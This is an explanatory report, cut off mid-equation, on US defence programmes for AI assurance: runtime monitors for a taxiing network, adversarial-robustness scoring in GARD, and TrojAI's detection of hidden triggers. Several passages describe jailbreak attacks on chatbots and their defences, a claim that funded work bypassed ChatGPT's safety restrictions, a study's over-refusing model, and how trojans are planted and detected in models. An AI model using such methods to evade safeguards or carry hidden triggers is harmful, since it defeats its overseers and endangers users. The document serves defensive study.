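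The team surrounded the taxiing network with monitors that estimate the plane's offset by other means. The preferred monitor uses the satellite-navigation signal. If that signal is missing or less accurate, a conventional computer-vision program looks for the painted line. If neither is available, a third monitor extrapolates from the last good estimate using inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. A selector continually chooses the most trustworthy monitor, and a contingency manager compares its reading with the limits and issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume normal speed.

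The trusted controller in this demonstration therefore does little more than brake the plane. That is enough on a runway, where a stationary plane is usually safe. Cofer's team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct. This was feasible because both are small pieces of conventional logic.

To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained the network badly. It trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times the monitors intervened and kept the plane safe. These were demonstrations on chosen cases, and Cofer's slides give no failure rates.

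Koutsoukos describes a more general monitor in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. It scores how unusual each new input is and raises an alarm if hardly any known normal examples are as unusual. Koutsoukos evaluated it on airport images, a self-driving simulator and an autonomous underwater vehicle. The monitor needs no second way to measure position, but it can detect only that an input is unfamiliar, not whether the network is wrong about it.

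A monitor works for a network of any size because it tracks the plane's behaviour. It needs a stated limit, a second way of measuring whether the system is near that limit, and a safe action to fall back on. Cofer himself asked whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component. They can for taxiing, because satellite navigation already measures the plane's position. There is no equivalent signal for a language model summarising a legal document, and the only available check might be another language model. Safeguarded AI, a later British programme, still set out to build formal guarantees around frontier AI.

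### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case turns these results into an argument that a certifier can inspect. For taxiing, the main claim is that the aircraft will not run off the side of the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) identifies the hazard as the aircraft exceeding its allowed offset from the centreline, and gives two of the many possible causes: a controller fault that steers the aircraft away from the centreline, and centreline markings that the camera can't see.

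Each cause needs its own claim and evidence. An engineer could address the controller fault by analysing the steering equations. Hidden markings are harder to address because the network failed at a runway intersection in Fremont's tests. The argument for that cause has to rely on a monitor that doesn't need the markings and on proof that the contingency manager will respond to the monitor. Cofer's team wrote its case in Resolute, a language that ties the argument to a model of the system's design, so a computer can check whether the two agree.

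The computer re-evaluates a dynamic assurance case during operation. If the satellite signal drops out during taxiing, the evidence that relied on it no longer holds, and the case should reflect the loss with a lower confidence level. Neema's targets counted pieces of conditional evidence for this reason. The method works when engineers can list what might go wrong, and the list is finite because the network has one job.

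### What the programme had to show

In its June 2022 solicitation for the next programme, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools that could explore a system's behaviour comprehensively, monitors and recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. DARPA was assessing a programme it had funded, but the TaxiNet studies contain an example of each.

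Collins Aerospace's demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform came at the end of the first phase. For the second, Cofer listed a collision-avoidance problem in which a learned component proposes a route of five waypoints and the system must keep the aircraft clear of other traffic. Final scores against the 2017 targets and a closing date are hard to find. Neema's schedule ended in April 2022, but DARPA still called the programme "ongoing" that June. The result closest to a published target came from Fremont's team, which found and fixed serious faults using simulation alone. The target was to reduce physical trials, and the result doesn't show how many an aircraft would still need.

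DARPA also admitted two weaknesses. The only way to repair a faulty network was to retrain it, which might not remove the fault, as the runway intersection had shown. Switching to a safe fallback protected the vehicle, but a vehicle that keeps falling back can't finish its mission. With ANSR, DARPA tried to fix the learned component itself, so part of Assured Autonomy's problem counts as replaced.

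### ANSR and the bet against scale

DARPA issued the ANSR solicitation, HR001122S0039, on 1 June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. In it, DARPA called industry's move towards models with hundreds of billions of parameters unsustainable because of the computing power and data required. It also considered the trend a poor fit for the military, which often has little data and limited access to cloud computing, and needs systems that it can audit and that work in unfamiliar environments. DARPA concluded that prevailing trends were "not conducive to the assurability and trustworthiness needs" of defence applications.

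The alternative was neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. DARPA acknowledged that rules alone had failed too. Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense, had tens of millions of rules and still fell short on many real tasks. ANSR's hypothesis was that deeply integrating the two approaches would work better than using either alone. In one study that DARPA cited, researchers trained an agent whose policy was a small program. People could read and verify the program, and the agent avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In another, symbolic reasoning corrected a neural network's errors about where objects were in a scene, and accuracy was 30 to 40 per cent above the baseline in several cases.

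DARPA planned to test the technology on a scouting mission in a crowded city. A soldier would pick an area, and an autonomous system would explore it without a remote operator, work out who and what was there, and build a shared map. DARPA wanted a tenfold improvement over current baselines, which it put at 60 per cent accuracy for recognising objects and 40 per cent or less for recognising activities. Evaluators would then change the scene, for instance by altering the kinds of people and vehicles, and performance was supposed to fall by less than 5 per cent. Teams also had to map an "assured region", the situations in which they could prove the system met its specification, and estimate the risk outside it. These goals are much looser than staying within 1.5 metres of a line. DARPA expected its evaluators to refine the measures, and admitted that trustworthiness was hard to quantify.

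The argument against scale has proved a poor forecast about industry. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) notes that the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and equivalent ones to Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later. The department had previously called very large models unsuitable. Its objections about auditing and about computing power in the field are harder to dismiss, since buying a model does not make it easier to inspect.

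It is unclear whether ANSR's own teams came to use such models. The solicitation didn't forbid it, and listed "generative models" among the methods that bidders might use. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams in September, well after Llama's release, but restated the old question of how to build "robust, assured, and therefore trustworthy" systems. SRI, a research institute, received $5.4 million, and its project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, repeats DARPA's description of the programme.

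Researchers elsewhere in the field did combine foundation models with symbolic reasoning. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) describes a system that uses BLIP, an image-and-text foundation model, to perceive a scene and a logic program to reason about it. The system's developers say that the logic program can carry formal guarantees, but that BLIP is hard to interpret and its future behaviour is hard to guarantee. If BLIP misperceives the scene, the logic program reasons correctly from false facts. TaxiNet had the same problem, though its network was far smaller.

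ANSR's funding suggests that the programme is close to its end. Forecast International, using the Pentagon's budget documents, lists $9.6 million for the 2023 fiscal year, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026. Its analyst attributed the last drop to an administrative realignment and, probably, to the programme nearing completion. On the original schedule, though, the final phase, with live exercises at military sites, would have run from October 2025 to January 2027. Funding therefore fell by about four-fifths just as the most expensive tests were due. DARPA may have paid for them in advance or scaled them down, but it does not seem to have announced either, or published results from a live mission.

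DARPA continued to pursue the idea after the budget ended. In 2026 it invited proposals for CLARA, which also aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. One prospective bidder asked about building on a foundation model and whether teams would get access to its hidden settings. DARPA (2026) answered that it did not expect to provide such models or access to them, and that performers must pay for their own computing. This suggests that bidders now treat foundation models as standard components, but DARPA leaves them to find models open enough to study.

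### The small networks are still there

The problem Assured Autonomy worked on is still relevant because vehicles never stopped using small networks. An aircraft has to process each camera image on board within a fraction of a second, which favours a compact model built for a single purpose. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still uses the taxiing task, with a simulated robot and MobileNetV2, a network designed to need little computation. Warwick reported in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing had demonstrated learned taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames centre, in a project with the European aviation regulator to work out what the rules should require. The French programme Confiance.ai and Germany's KI Absicherung worked on the same kind of problem for their industries. DARPA said in its solicitation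 for SABER, a programme on battlefield AI, that discriminative models, which interpret data rather than generate it, would be widely used in near-term military systems.

This is a good defence of the goals but a weaker one of the proofs. A regulator deciding whether a plane may steer itself still needs a stated limit, evidence that the plane stays within it and a plan for when the network fails, and chatbots haven't changed that. But even in 2020 the industrial taxiing network was far larger than the one researchers could verify, so the gap between the networks engineers install and those they can verify existed before language models arrived. Run-time monitors have lasted better because they don't depend on the network being small. They will still work for larger models wherever an engineer can measure the thing that must not happen.

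## GARD, DARPA's programme on deceptive inputs

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme (GARD) dealt with opponents who choose inputs to make a model fail, whereas Assured Autonomy dealt mostly with accidental failures, such as a taxiing aircraft steering badly because of its own shadow. DARPA's example at the launch in February 2019 was a model that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, although the changes would not have misled a person. Unlike the Explainable AI programme, GARD had numerical targets for every phase, so outsiders could check whether the teams met them if DARPA published the scores.

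### What defenders could do in 2019

DARPA described an arms race that the defenders were losing. Researchers answered each new defence with a better attack, and the attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target system. The field appeared "increasingly pessimistic", and recent theory suggested that attacks on deep neural networks were inevitable.

The most promising defence was adversarial training. In each round of training, software crafts attacks on the current model and adds the altered images to the training data with their correct labels, so the model learns to answer correctly anyway. The developer looks for weights θ that achieve

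min over θ of E[ max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ], where the max runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and *L* measures the model's error. The attacker looks for the change no larger than ε that causes the most error, and the developer looks for the weights that keep that error as low as possible. For example, ε might limit each pixel's change to 3 per cent of its brightness range.

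DARPA credited this method with working against any attack that stays within the limit, however the attacker finds it. But training with it was slow, and it protected a model only against the type of change the developer had chosen in advance. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal, so a limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't cover it.

DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for trying those defences in realistic scenarios. It ruled out research that defended only against specific attacks.

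### Open-ended attacks, fixed inputs

Teams had to defend against attacks already published and any that appeared during the programme's four years. A separate testbed team would add the new attacks as researchers published them. An attacker might know all of a model's weights, only be able to send it inputs and see the outputs, or know almost nothing about it. Attacks could alter a digital image or a physical object in front of the camera, or corrupt the training data. DARPA barred the teams from inventing attacks to advance their own research, and barred organisations that built defences from building the testbed.

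Leaving the attacks open was a sensible precaution, since a defence that beat only the attacks of 2019 would have proved little in 2023.

The solicitation was much less flexible about what the teams had to defend. The programme's required modalities were images, audio and video. Text was optional, as were infrared, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a type of camera hardware modelled on the nervous system. DARPA set no target for text, and it expected a team that took on an extra modality to bring its own measures of success.

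The tests became harder with each phase, as DARPA had planned. The first phase used one sensor at a time, and its audio tests involved 20 speakers with the same accent and language. The second added multiple cameras and microphones. The third combined modalities, such as sound with video, and introduced defences that could adapt or gather more data during an attack. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world. DARPA allowed systems other than classifiers, including ones that use reinforcement learning, but set numerical targets only for images, sound or video.

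Intel's team was typical. I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* describes a four-year project with Georgia Tech, with Intel as prime contractor, to make object detection more resistant to attack. Object detection was a central problem for military AI in 2019 and still is. But a company with a four-year contract, a staff of vision specialists and a review every six months has little reason to switch to chatbots in the final year.

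### How DARPA scored a defence

DARPA built its two main scores from four measurements of accuracy:

- *N* is the system's accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- *P* is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- *B* is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as adversarial training.
- *M* is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence restores. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares how much accuracy the new and existing defences restore.

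DFOM = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

DIBD = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

Suppose a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time (*N* = 0.80). An attack cuts its accuracy to 5 per cent (*P* = 0.05). The existing defence raises it to 35 per cent (*B* = 0.35), and a new defence instead raises it to 50 per cent (*M* = 0.50). DFOM is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, so the new defence restores 60 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack. DIBD is 0.45/0.30 = 1.5, so the new defence restores 1.5 times as much accuracy as the existing one.

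The table gives DARPA's targets as DFOM / DIBD. The last two columns show how weak the existing defence must be for a team to have any chance of reaching the DIBD target.

| Phase | Images | Sound and video | Most the old defence can restore: images | Most the old defence can restore: sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.3 / 1.3 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.7 / 10 | 50% | 10% |
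| 3 | above 0.95 / 3 | above 0.95 / 100 | 33% | 1% |

The defence in the example passes the first phase and fails the second on both scores. No defence could pass the third, because a DIBD above 3 would require *M* to be above 0.95, and the system is right only 80 per cent of the time when nobody is attacking it.

This ceiling applies generally. Dividing the top and bottom of the DIBD formula by *N* − *P* shows that DIBD is the new defence's DFOM divided by the old defence's DFOM. A defence that restores everything has *M* = *N* and a DFOM of 1, so

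DIBD ≤ 1 / DFOM of the baseline, as long as *M* ≤ *N*

In the example, the old defence has a DFOM of 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, so the highest possible DIBD is 2.5. A DIBD above 100 is possible only if the old defence restores less than 1 per cent of the lost accuracy. *M* can exceed *N* if the new system is better at the task than the original, but then the score no longer measures defence alone.

DARPA may have set such a high target because there was almost nothing to compare with. It noted in 2019 that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems and no defences against them. But a ratio with a tiny denominator is very unstable. If *N* stays at 0.80 and *P* at 0.05, and the old audio defence reaches an accuracy of 0.055, a perfect new defence scores 150. If the old defence reaches 0.060 instead, the perfect defence scores 75 and fails. On a test of 1,000 recordings, the old defence's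 two accuracies differ by five recordings.

The target also depended on rival defences staying poor. If other researchers had published a mediocre audio defence that restored a tenth of the lost accuracy, and DARPA had adopted it as the baseline, the final target would have become unreachable. DIBD is useful for ranking two defences on the same test, but it is a bad target to set four years ahead because whether anyone can reach it depends on the strength of the baseline.

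DFOM doesn't have this problem. Any system could in principle meet the final target of 0.95, though it is very demanding. In the example, the attack removes 75 points of accuracy, and the defence would have to restore more than 71 of them.

Even a full set of final scores would have needed some interpretation, partly because DARPA's wording was ambiguous. It wrote that each target "must be in the 90th percentile" of the scores from random samples of test inputs. Taken literally, this meant a team could pass if its best tenth of samples reached the target. DARPA may have meant that nine samples in ten had to reach it, which is far harder. It also planned to weigh the scores against other measures, such as the amount of computation required, and said that a defence might beat its target and still need too much computation to be practical.

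### The tools, and the missing scores

DARPA released GARD's main public products in December 2021, just past the programme's halfway point. DARPA (2021) described a testbed called Armory, which runs a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Armory relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that predates GARD and that the programme's researchers extended. The release also included APRICOT, a set of images for testing attacks that use printed patches to fool object detectors. Google Research contributed a collection of deliberately broken defences, which developers could practise on to learn how promising ideas fail.

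Bruce Draper, the programme manager at the time, compared the approach to cryptography, where specialists trust a method more after many people have tried to break it. According to DARPA, researchers often believed a defence worked across many attacks, then found it failed against small variations. A testbed that anyone can run makes such mistakes easier to catch, and it can accept new attacks without a change to the programme's goals.

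DARPA does not appear to have published how the defences performed in the final evaluations. Its programme page lists the tools but gives no DFOM or DIBD figures for any phase. The closest thing to an overall assessment is a comment by Matt Turek, by then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, he said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against altered sensor data and physical attacks. Any defence with a DIBD just over 1 would fit that description, but the final targets were 3 for images and 100 for sound and video.

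Researchers in the field were pessimistic about perfect defences. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), from a University of Maryland group, appeared three months before GARD's planned end and describes perfect robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network as "elusive, even under small perturbations". DARPA's final image target was close to perfect, and it planned to include attackers with full knowledge in the final phase. The teams are therefore unlikely to have met the target in those tests, though they may have done much better against weaker attackers. The scores would be needed to confirm this.

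### The money trail to language models

The evidence for a shift in GARD towards language models comes from grant acknowledgements in several 2023 papers that name the programme. No amended solicitation or new set of targets shows DARPA making this change.

| Date | Paper | Subject | Month of GARD's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | *A Watermark for Large Language Models* | Marking a model's text so that software can recognise it | 38 |
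| March 2023 | *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* | Telling machine-written text from human writing | 40 |
| June 2023 | *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* | Whether the marks survive in practice | 43 |
| September 2023 | *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* | Provable protection against hostile prompts | 46 |

The earliest paper came two months after ChatGPT and a month before Llama, so some GARD researchers were working on language models well before a formal redirection could have taken effect. Some of this work fitted GARD's aims better than the rest. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that helps people trace text after the model has written it, whereas GARD's stated aim was to stop hostile inputs from causing errors. The two are still related, because someone who rewrites a passage to hide its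 origin is trying to deceive a detector, which is a classifier.

The work on certified defences is much closer to the 2019 goals. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can succeed, and DARPA had asked for defences with "performance bounds" that depended on the threat. Hostile prompts also fit GARD's subject, since they are manipulated inputs.

The acknowledgements are weaker evidence than the list of titles suggests. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) credits GARD along with eight other sources of support, among them the Office of Naval Research, Amazon and the charity Open Philanthropy. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), which came out five months later, repeats the acknowledgement word for word. The group probably attached a standing list of its grants to each paper, so the credit doesn't show how much GARD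 money went into either one.

The other two papers, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) and *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), share six award numbers, including GARD's, and the second lists 15 sources of support in all. Both identify GARD by its solicitation number, HR001119S0026, so a reader can connect them to the programme but not to a particular team's contract.

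The clearest acknowledgement of GARD funding is in a paper on images, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, which names DARPA as its only funder and gives the same solicitation number. It appeared in November 2024, a year after GARD's planned end. Five papers are too few to show how the whole programme spent its money, but they are consistent with GARD continuing to fund image research while some of its university teams, which had several grants at once, followed the field into language models.

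*Baseline Defenses* came from the same Maryland group as the watermark work and applied GARD's kind of question to chatbots, so it is the obvious paper to add to the list. It has no acknowledgements in the usual place, between its conclusion and its references, so it can't serve as evidence of GARD funding. It is more useful as a test of how well GARD's methods carry over to chatbots.

### GARD's scores applied to a chatbot

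Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can sometimes defeat this by adding text to the request that may look like gibberish to a person. *Baseline Defenses* tested several defences against an automated attack of this type that other researchers had published in July 2023.

One defence changes how a request is split up before the model processes it. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, often whole words or parts of words. The researchers suspected that the attack relied on particular combinations of tokens, so they randomly broke some tokens into smaller pieces. They tested this on three open models and counted how often each complied with harmful requests.

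The last column below gives a DFOM calculated from the paper's figures, with a refusal counted as the correct answer. The paper itself doesn't use GARD's scores.

| Model | Complied, no attack | Complied, under attack | Complied, attack with defence | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 6% | 79% | 52% | 0.37 |
| Guanaco | 31% | 95% | 52% | 0.67 |
| Falcon | 78% | 70% | 78% | 1.0 |

The defence restored about a third of Vicuna's lost refusals and two-thirds of Guanaco's, which would have met GARD's first DFOM target but not its second.

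Falcon scores a perfect 1.0 even though the defence made it slightly worse. It complied with most harmful requests before any attack, and the attack, which the researchers had developed on the other two models, happened to make it comply a little less often. *N* − *P* is therefore negative, and so is *M* − *P*, so dividing one by the other gives a perfect score. DARPA had warned that a team could game a related measure by pairing a weak attack with a weak defence. Falcon's score was perfect without any gaming, because the formula assumes that the system works well when nobody is attacking it. That is normally true of an image classifier chosen for a test, but a chatbot's refusals may be poor from the start.

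A model that refuses everything creates a worse problem. Refusing every harmful request gives *M* = 1, which is higher than *N* for any model that sometimes answers one, so its DFOM would be above 1. The Maryland researchers came close to building such a model when they trained one to prefer refusals and move away from harmful answers. It repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. When they used fewer harmful examples, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt. They called it practically unusable and did not report its robustness.

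DARPA could evaluate image classifiers with one measure, accuracy, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture scores very poorly. A chatbot needs one measure for refusing harmful requests and another for helping with ordinary ones. Breaking up tokens reduced Vicuna's win rate from 54 to 48 per cent on a standard test that compares answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. GARD's two scores, applied to refusals, would not measure this loss of usefulness.

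Even the refusal count in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* is rough, because the paper counts an answer as a successful attack unless it contains one of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A confused or useless reply without such a phrase therefore counts as compliance.

DIBD is even harder to carry over because it needs an established defence to compare with. GARD suggested adversarial training as the baseline, but it did not work for language models. Attacking an image classifier can take a single calculation of how the output responds to each pixel. Attacking a language model took thousands of runs, and one attack could take hours on several graphics processors, so crafting new ones at every step of training was impractical. The researchers tried a version that needed less computation, mixing harmful prompts written by people into the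 training data. The model's compliance under attack stayed at 96 per cent, and its score on ordinary instructions fell from 48.5 to 45.0 per cent.

Simpler methods did better than they had with images. Filters that look for unnatural text, and software that rephrases a request before the model sees it, were surprisingly hard for the attacker to get around. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, GARD's team had hoped that a common set of techniques would work across AI models. In this comparison, the leading image defence failed on text, while defences that had disappointed researchers in vision were among the best available. The researchers warned that this might not last, because better methods of searching for hostile text would put language models in the same position as image models.

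The Maryland researchers also disagreed with GARD about which attackers matter. DARPA wanted tests with attackers who know everything about a model. It also valued attacks that need no knowledge of the target, because these defeat any defence that works only by hiding the model. The researchers replied, in effect, that hiding the model works better than specialists admit. They gave Apple's Face ID and YouTube's system for spotting copyrighted material as examples of products whose security depends largely on secrecy. They thought the focus on attackers with full knowledge was no longer useful.

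Both positions are reasonable for different buyers. A company that sells access to a chatbot can keep the weights secret, so an attacker has to work through its interface. An army that puts a model in a drone has to assume the enemy will capture the drone. GARD's harsher assumption suits that case and anyone who uses an open-weight model, because an attacker can download the same weights.

### The manager's remarks and the wind-down

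Alvaro Velasquez joined DARPA in August 2022, and his DARPA profile lists GARD among seven entries, along with Assured Autonomy and ANSR. On 31 October 2023, a month before GARD was due to end, he told a defence industry symposium that work he had funded "under one of my programs" had completely bypassed the safety restrictions on language models, including ChatGPT. The Washington Times (2023) quotes him as saying that such models are "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend".

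Velasquez's remark shows that DARPA was paying for attacks on language models by late 2023, but it is weak evidence that GARD itself turned to language models in its last months. He didn't name the programme, and the newspaper mentions a different one of his, Reverse Engineering of Deceptions. The work also fits GARD poorly, because DARPA had told GARD's teams to rely on published attacks and not to develop new ones. The remark does confirm that someone responsible for GARD knew how exposed the new models were.

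The programme was winding down by then. DefenseScoop, citing the Pentagon's budget documents, reports a request of $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. That matches the original 48-month schedule, which ran to the end of November 2023, two months into fiscal 2024. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the rest of the department adopt AI. Turek expected that office to adapt them to military needs. His examples were still noise patterns in sensor data and stickers that make a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

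### Expired on schedule

DARPA seems never to have rewritten GARD's goals. DOT&E's published summary gives them in their original terms, and they lapsed when the programme ended on schedule, still addressing the same problem and the same kind of model. This conclusion is less certain because the final evaluation is missing. Without it, it is also unclear whether the teams narrowed the work along the way, for instance by giving up on the sound and video targets, for which DARPA had set final scores that were very hard to reach. The papers on language models don't amount to a change of goals, since universities wrote them with money from many funders.

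DARPA could have tested language-model defences under GARD's existing rules. Text was an optional modality, and the attack of July 2023 was eligible because researchers had published it during the programme. But the attack appeared with four months left, and GARD had no target for text, no agreed baseline and no score that accounted for a model that refuses everything. Earlier work on text would probably have exposed the problem with the scores, even on the smaller language models of 2020 or 2021. Making text a required modality in 2019 would have required little from DARPA, at least compared with starting again.

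## TrojAI, IARPA's programme on hidden triggers

GARD ended with numerical targets for images and sound but no good way to score a defence for a language model. TrojAI was more flexible. IARPA defined the problem generally, as detecting whether someone has hidden a trigger in a finished model, and paid testers to build new tests every few months. The first test, in June 2020, used classifiers that read artificial road signs. By late 2024 the testers were planting trojans in language models with billions of parameters.

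### How a round worked

IARPA briefed prospective bidders in February 2019, published the solicitation in May and started the programme in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the removal of trojans. Reese and colleagues explain that a large model is often too valuable to discard whenever a detector flags it.

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) lists the four prime contractors as the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton Labs and SRI. Universities such as Purdue worked with them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, and three other laboratories helped it build models and analyse the results.

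A detection round had four steps.

1. The testers trained a batch of models, about half of them with trojans, and usually split it into a training set, a test set and a holdout set.
2. They published the training set with the answers, and the teams used it to build detectors.
3. Each team packed its detector into a single file that could run without help and sent it to NIST. NIST ran it on the hidden test models and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again roughly every 12 hours.
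4. The testers could then run the detector on the holdout set, to see whether the team had merely tuned it to the test set over many attempts.

NIST kept the test models to itself partly because a researcher who could experiment with a suspicious model might find the trojan by hand. IARPA wanted software that could find trojans automatically.

The testers also shrank the published training sets, from 1,000 example models in June 2020 to one clean model and one trojaned one in some later rounds. This brought the tests closer to the situation of a real buyer, who doesn't have hundreds of labelled models to learn from.

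The testers had produced 19,264 models by the end. The table shows some of the rounds, and its last column gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion and related methods. ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

| Round | What the models did | Models | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
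| June 2020 | Classified images | 1,200 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of a text | 2,664 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Located objects in images | 432 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Crossed the lava grid | 714 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Spotted malicious network traffic | 144 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text | 24 | 1.00 |

The testers wanted each round to be harder than the last, but the teams' scores did not worsen steadily. The teams did far worse on small networks that inspect internet traffic than they did two months later on language models with seven billion parameters. Scores therefore depend heavily on how the testers hid the trojans, as well as on the size or type of the model.

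Early triggers were coloured polygons on a road sign. Later ones worked only in a certain colour or on one part of the sign, or were filters that tinted the whole picture. In object detection, a patch on one zebra could make the model miss that animal while still finding the rest of the herd. In the malware rounds, the trigger had to be something a working file could contain, so the testers checked that each altered PDF description still matched a possible PDF. One simulated vehicle turned towards an obstacle when other objects in the scene began to tail or flank it.

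### How IARPA scored a detector

IARPA changed its main measure during the programme. At first, the leaderboard scored detectors by cross-entropy. A detector returns a probability *p* that a model contains a trojan, and its penalty is −ln *p* if the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. The score is the average penalty over all the models, so lower is better. For a clean model, the penalty is 0.9 if *p* is 0.6, 6.9 if *p* is 0.999, and infinite if *p* is 1.

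TrojAI scored detectors by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, and this penalised overconfidence more than error. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.69 without examining the models. In August 2020 a detector from Indiana University scored 6.19, although it ranked the models well above chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71. Reese and colleagues recall that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and learned to cap them so that one confident mistake couldn't ruin a score.

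The programme then made ROC-AUC its primary measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If a detector gives three trojaned models 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it orders eight of the nine trojaned-clean pairs correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.89. Only the order of the scores matters, so capping the probabilities no longer helps.

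The change to ROC-AUC was sensible for comparing research methods, but less helpful to the agencies meant to use the detectors. GARD's fixed targets would have benefited from a similar correction. An agency about to install one model has nothing to rank it against. It needs to know whether a score of 0.6 is bad enough to reject the model, and even a perfect ROC-AUC doesn't provide that threshold. Cross-entropy at least rewarded teams for well-calibrated probabilities.

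### Weight analysis

The first detection method never runs the suspicious model. It looks for signs of tampering in the model's weights.

One of the simplest detectors came from the University of California, San Diego. In the last layer of most image classifiers, each label has its own row of weights. A trojan that makes the classifier label any image "speed limit sign" causes that label's row to respond to a much wider range of inputs than the others, and positive weights build up there. The detector adds up each row and checks for an outlier. If nine rows add up to about 12 and the tenth adds up to 31, the tenth label is probably the attacker's target.

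This works only for trojans that affect every kind of input. ICSI used a more general procedure:

1. For each layer of each example model, calculate summary statistics, such as the smallest and largest weights, the average, the spread and the singular values (which measure the strength of the main patterns in a table of numbers).
2. Train an ordinary classifier on these statistics, with the labels "clean" and "trojaned".
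3. Calculate the same statistics for the suspicious model and ask the classifier for a probability.

The method can be fast and accurate. ICSI checked all the models in one malware round in about ten minutes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. It did as well on the lava grid and reached 0.95 on a question-answering round. It scored only 0.75 on object detection and took 34 hours.

The order of the units in a neural network is arbitrary, which makes it hard to compare the weights of different networks. If an engineer swaps two units, along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same answers, but a classifier that relies on the weight at a particular position will now read the wrong one. One solution is to sort the weights of each layer by size before comparing them. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of image classifiers and from 0.44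 to 0.90 on another, all trained from different random starting points. Sorting made results worse for models adapted from a shared parent, in one case reducing a perfect score to 0.80, because their weights already lined up and sorting discarded their positions.

All of TrojAI's language models were adapted from existing ones, because training them from scratch would have cost too much. This should have helped weight analysis, since a detector can subtract the parent model's weights and examine only the changes. But weight analysis has problems with large models. ICSI held the data and the type of trigger fixed and found that detection became less accurate as image classifiers grew. It suggested that a trojan in a bigger network can be spread across many tiny weight changes instead of a few conspicuous ones, though it warned that differences between architectures complicated the comparison.

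The other problem is the shortage of examples. The April 2024 round had 12 training models. If six were trojaned, a statistic unrelated to trojans would separate them perfectly from the clean ones about one time in 460. A detector that examined a million statistics would find about 2,000 that did this by chance. Testers can solve the shortage for small image classifiers by training another thousand, but not for language models of 13 gigabytes each.

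Weight analysis also gives the user very little to check, because it returns a probability without showing what the trojan does or what triggers it.

### Trigger inversion

The second method tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, it works roughly like this:

1. Choose a label *t* that an attacker might have picked as the target.
2. Take some clean images *x* with other labels and cover part of each with the same patch. The patch has a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which determines its shape and size.
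3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's score for *t*, and adjust the patch to raise that score while keeping it small.
4. Repeat this many times, then start again with the next label.

In symbols, the software looks for the *m* and *p* that minimise

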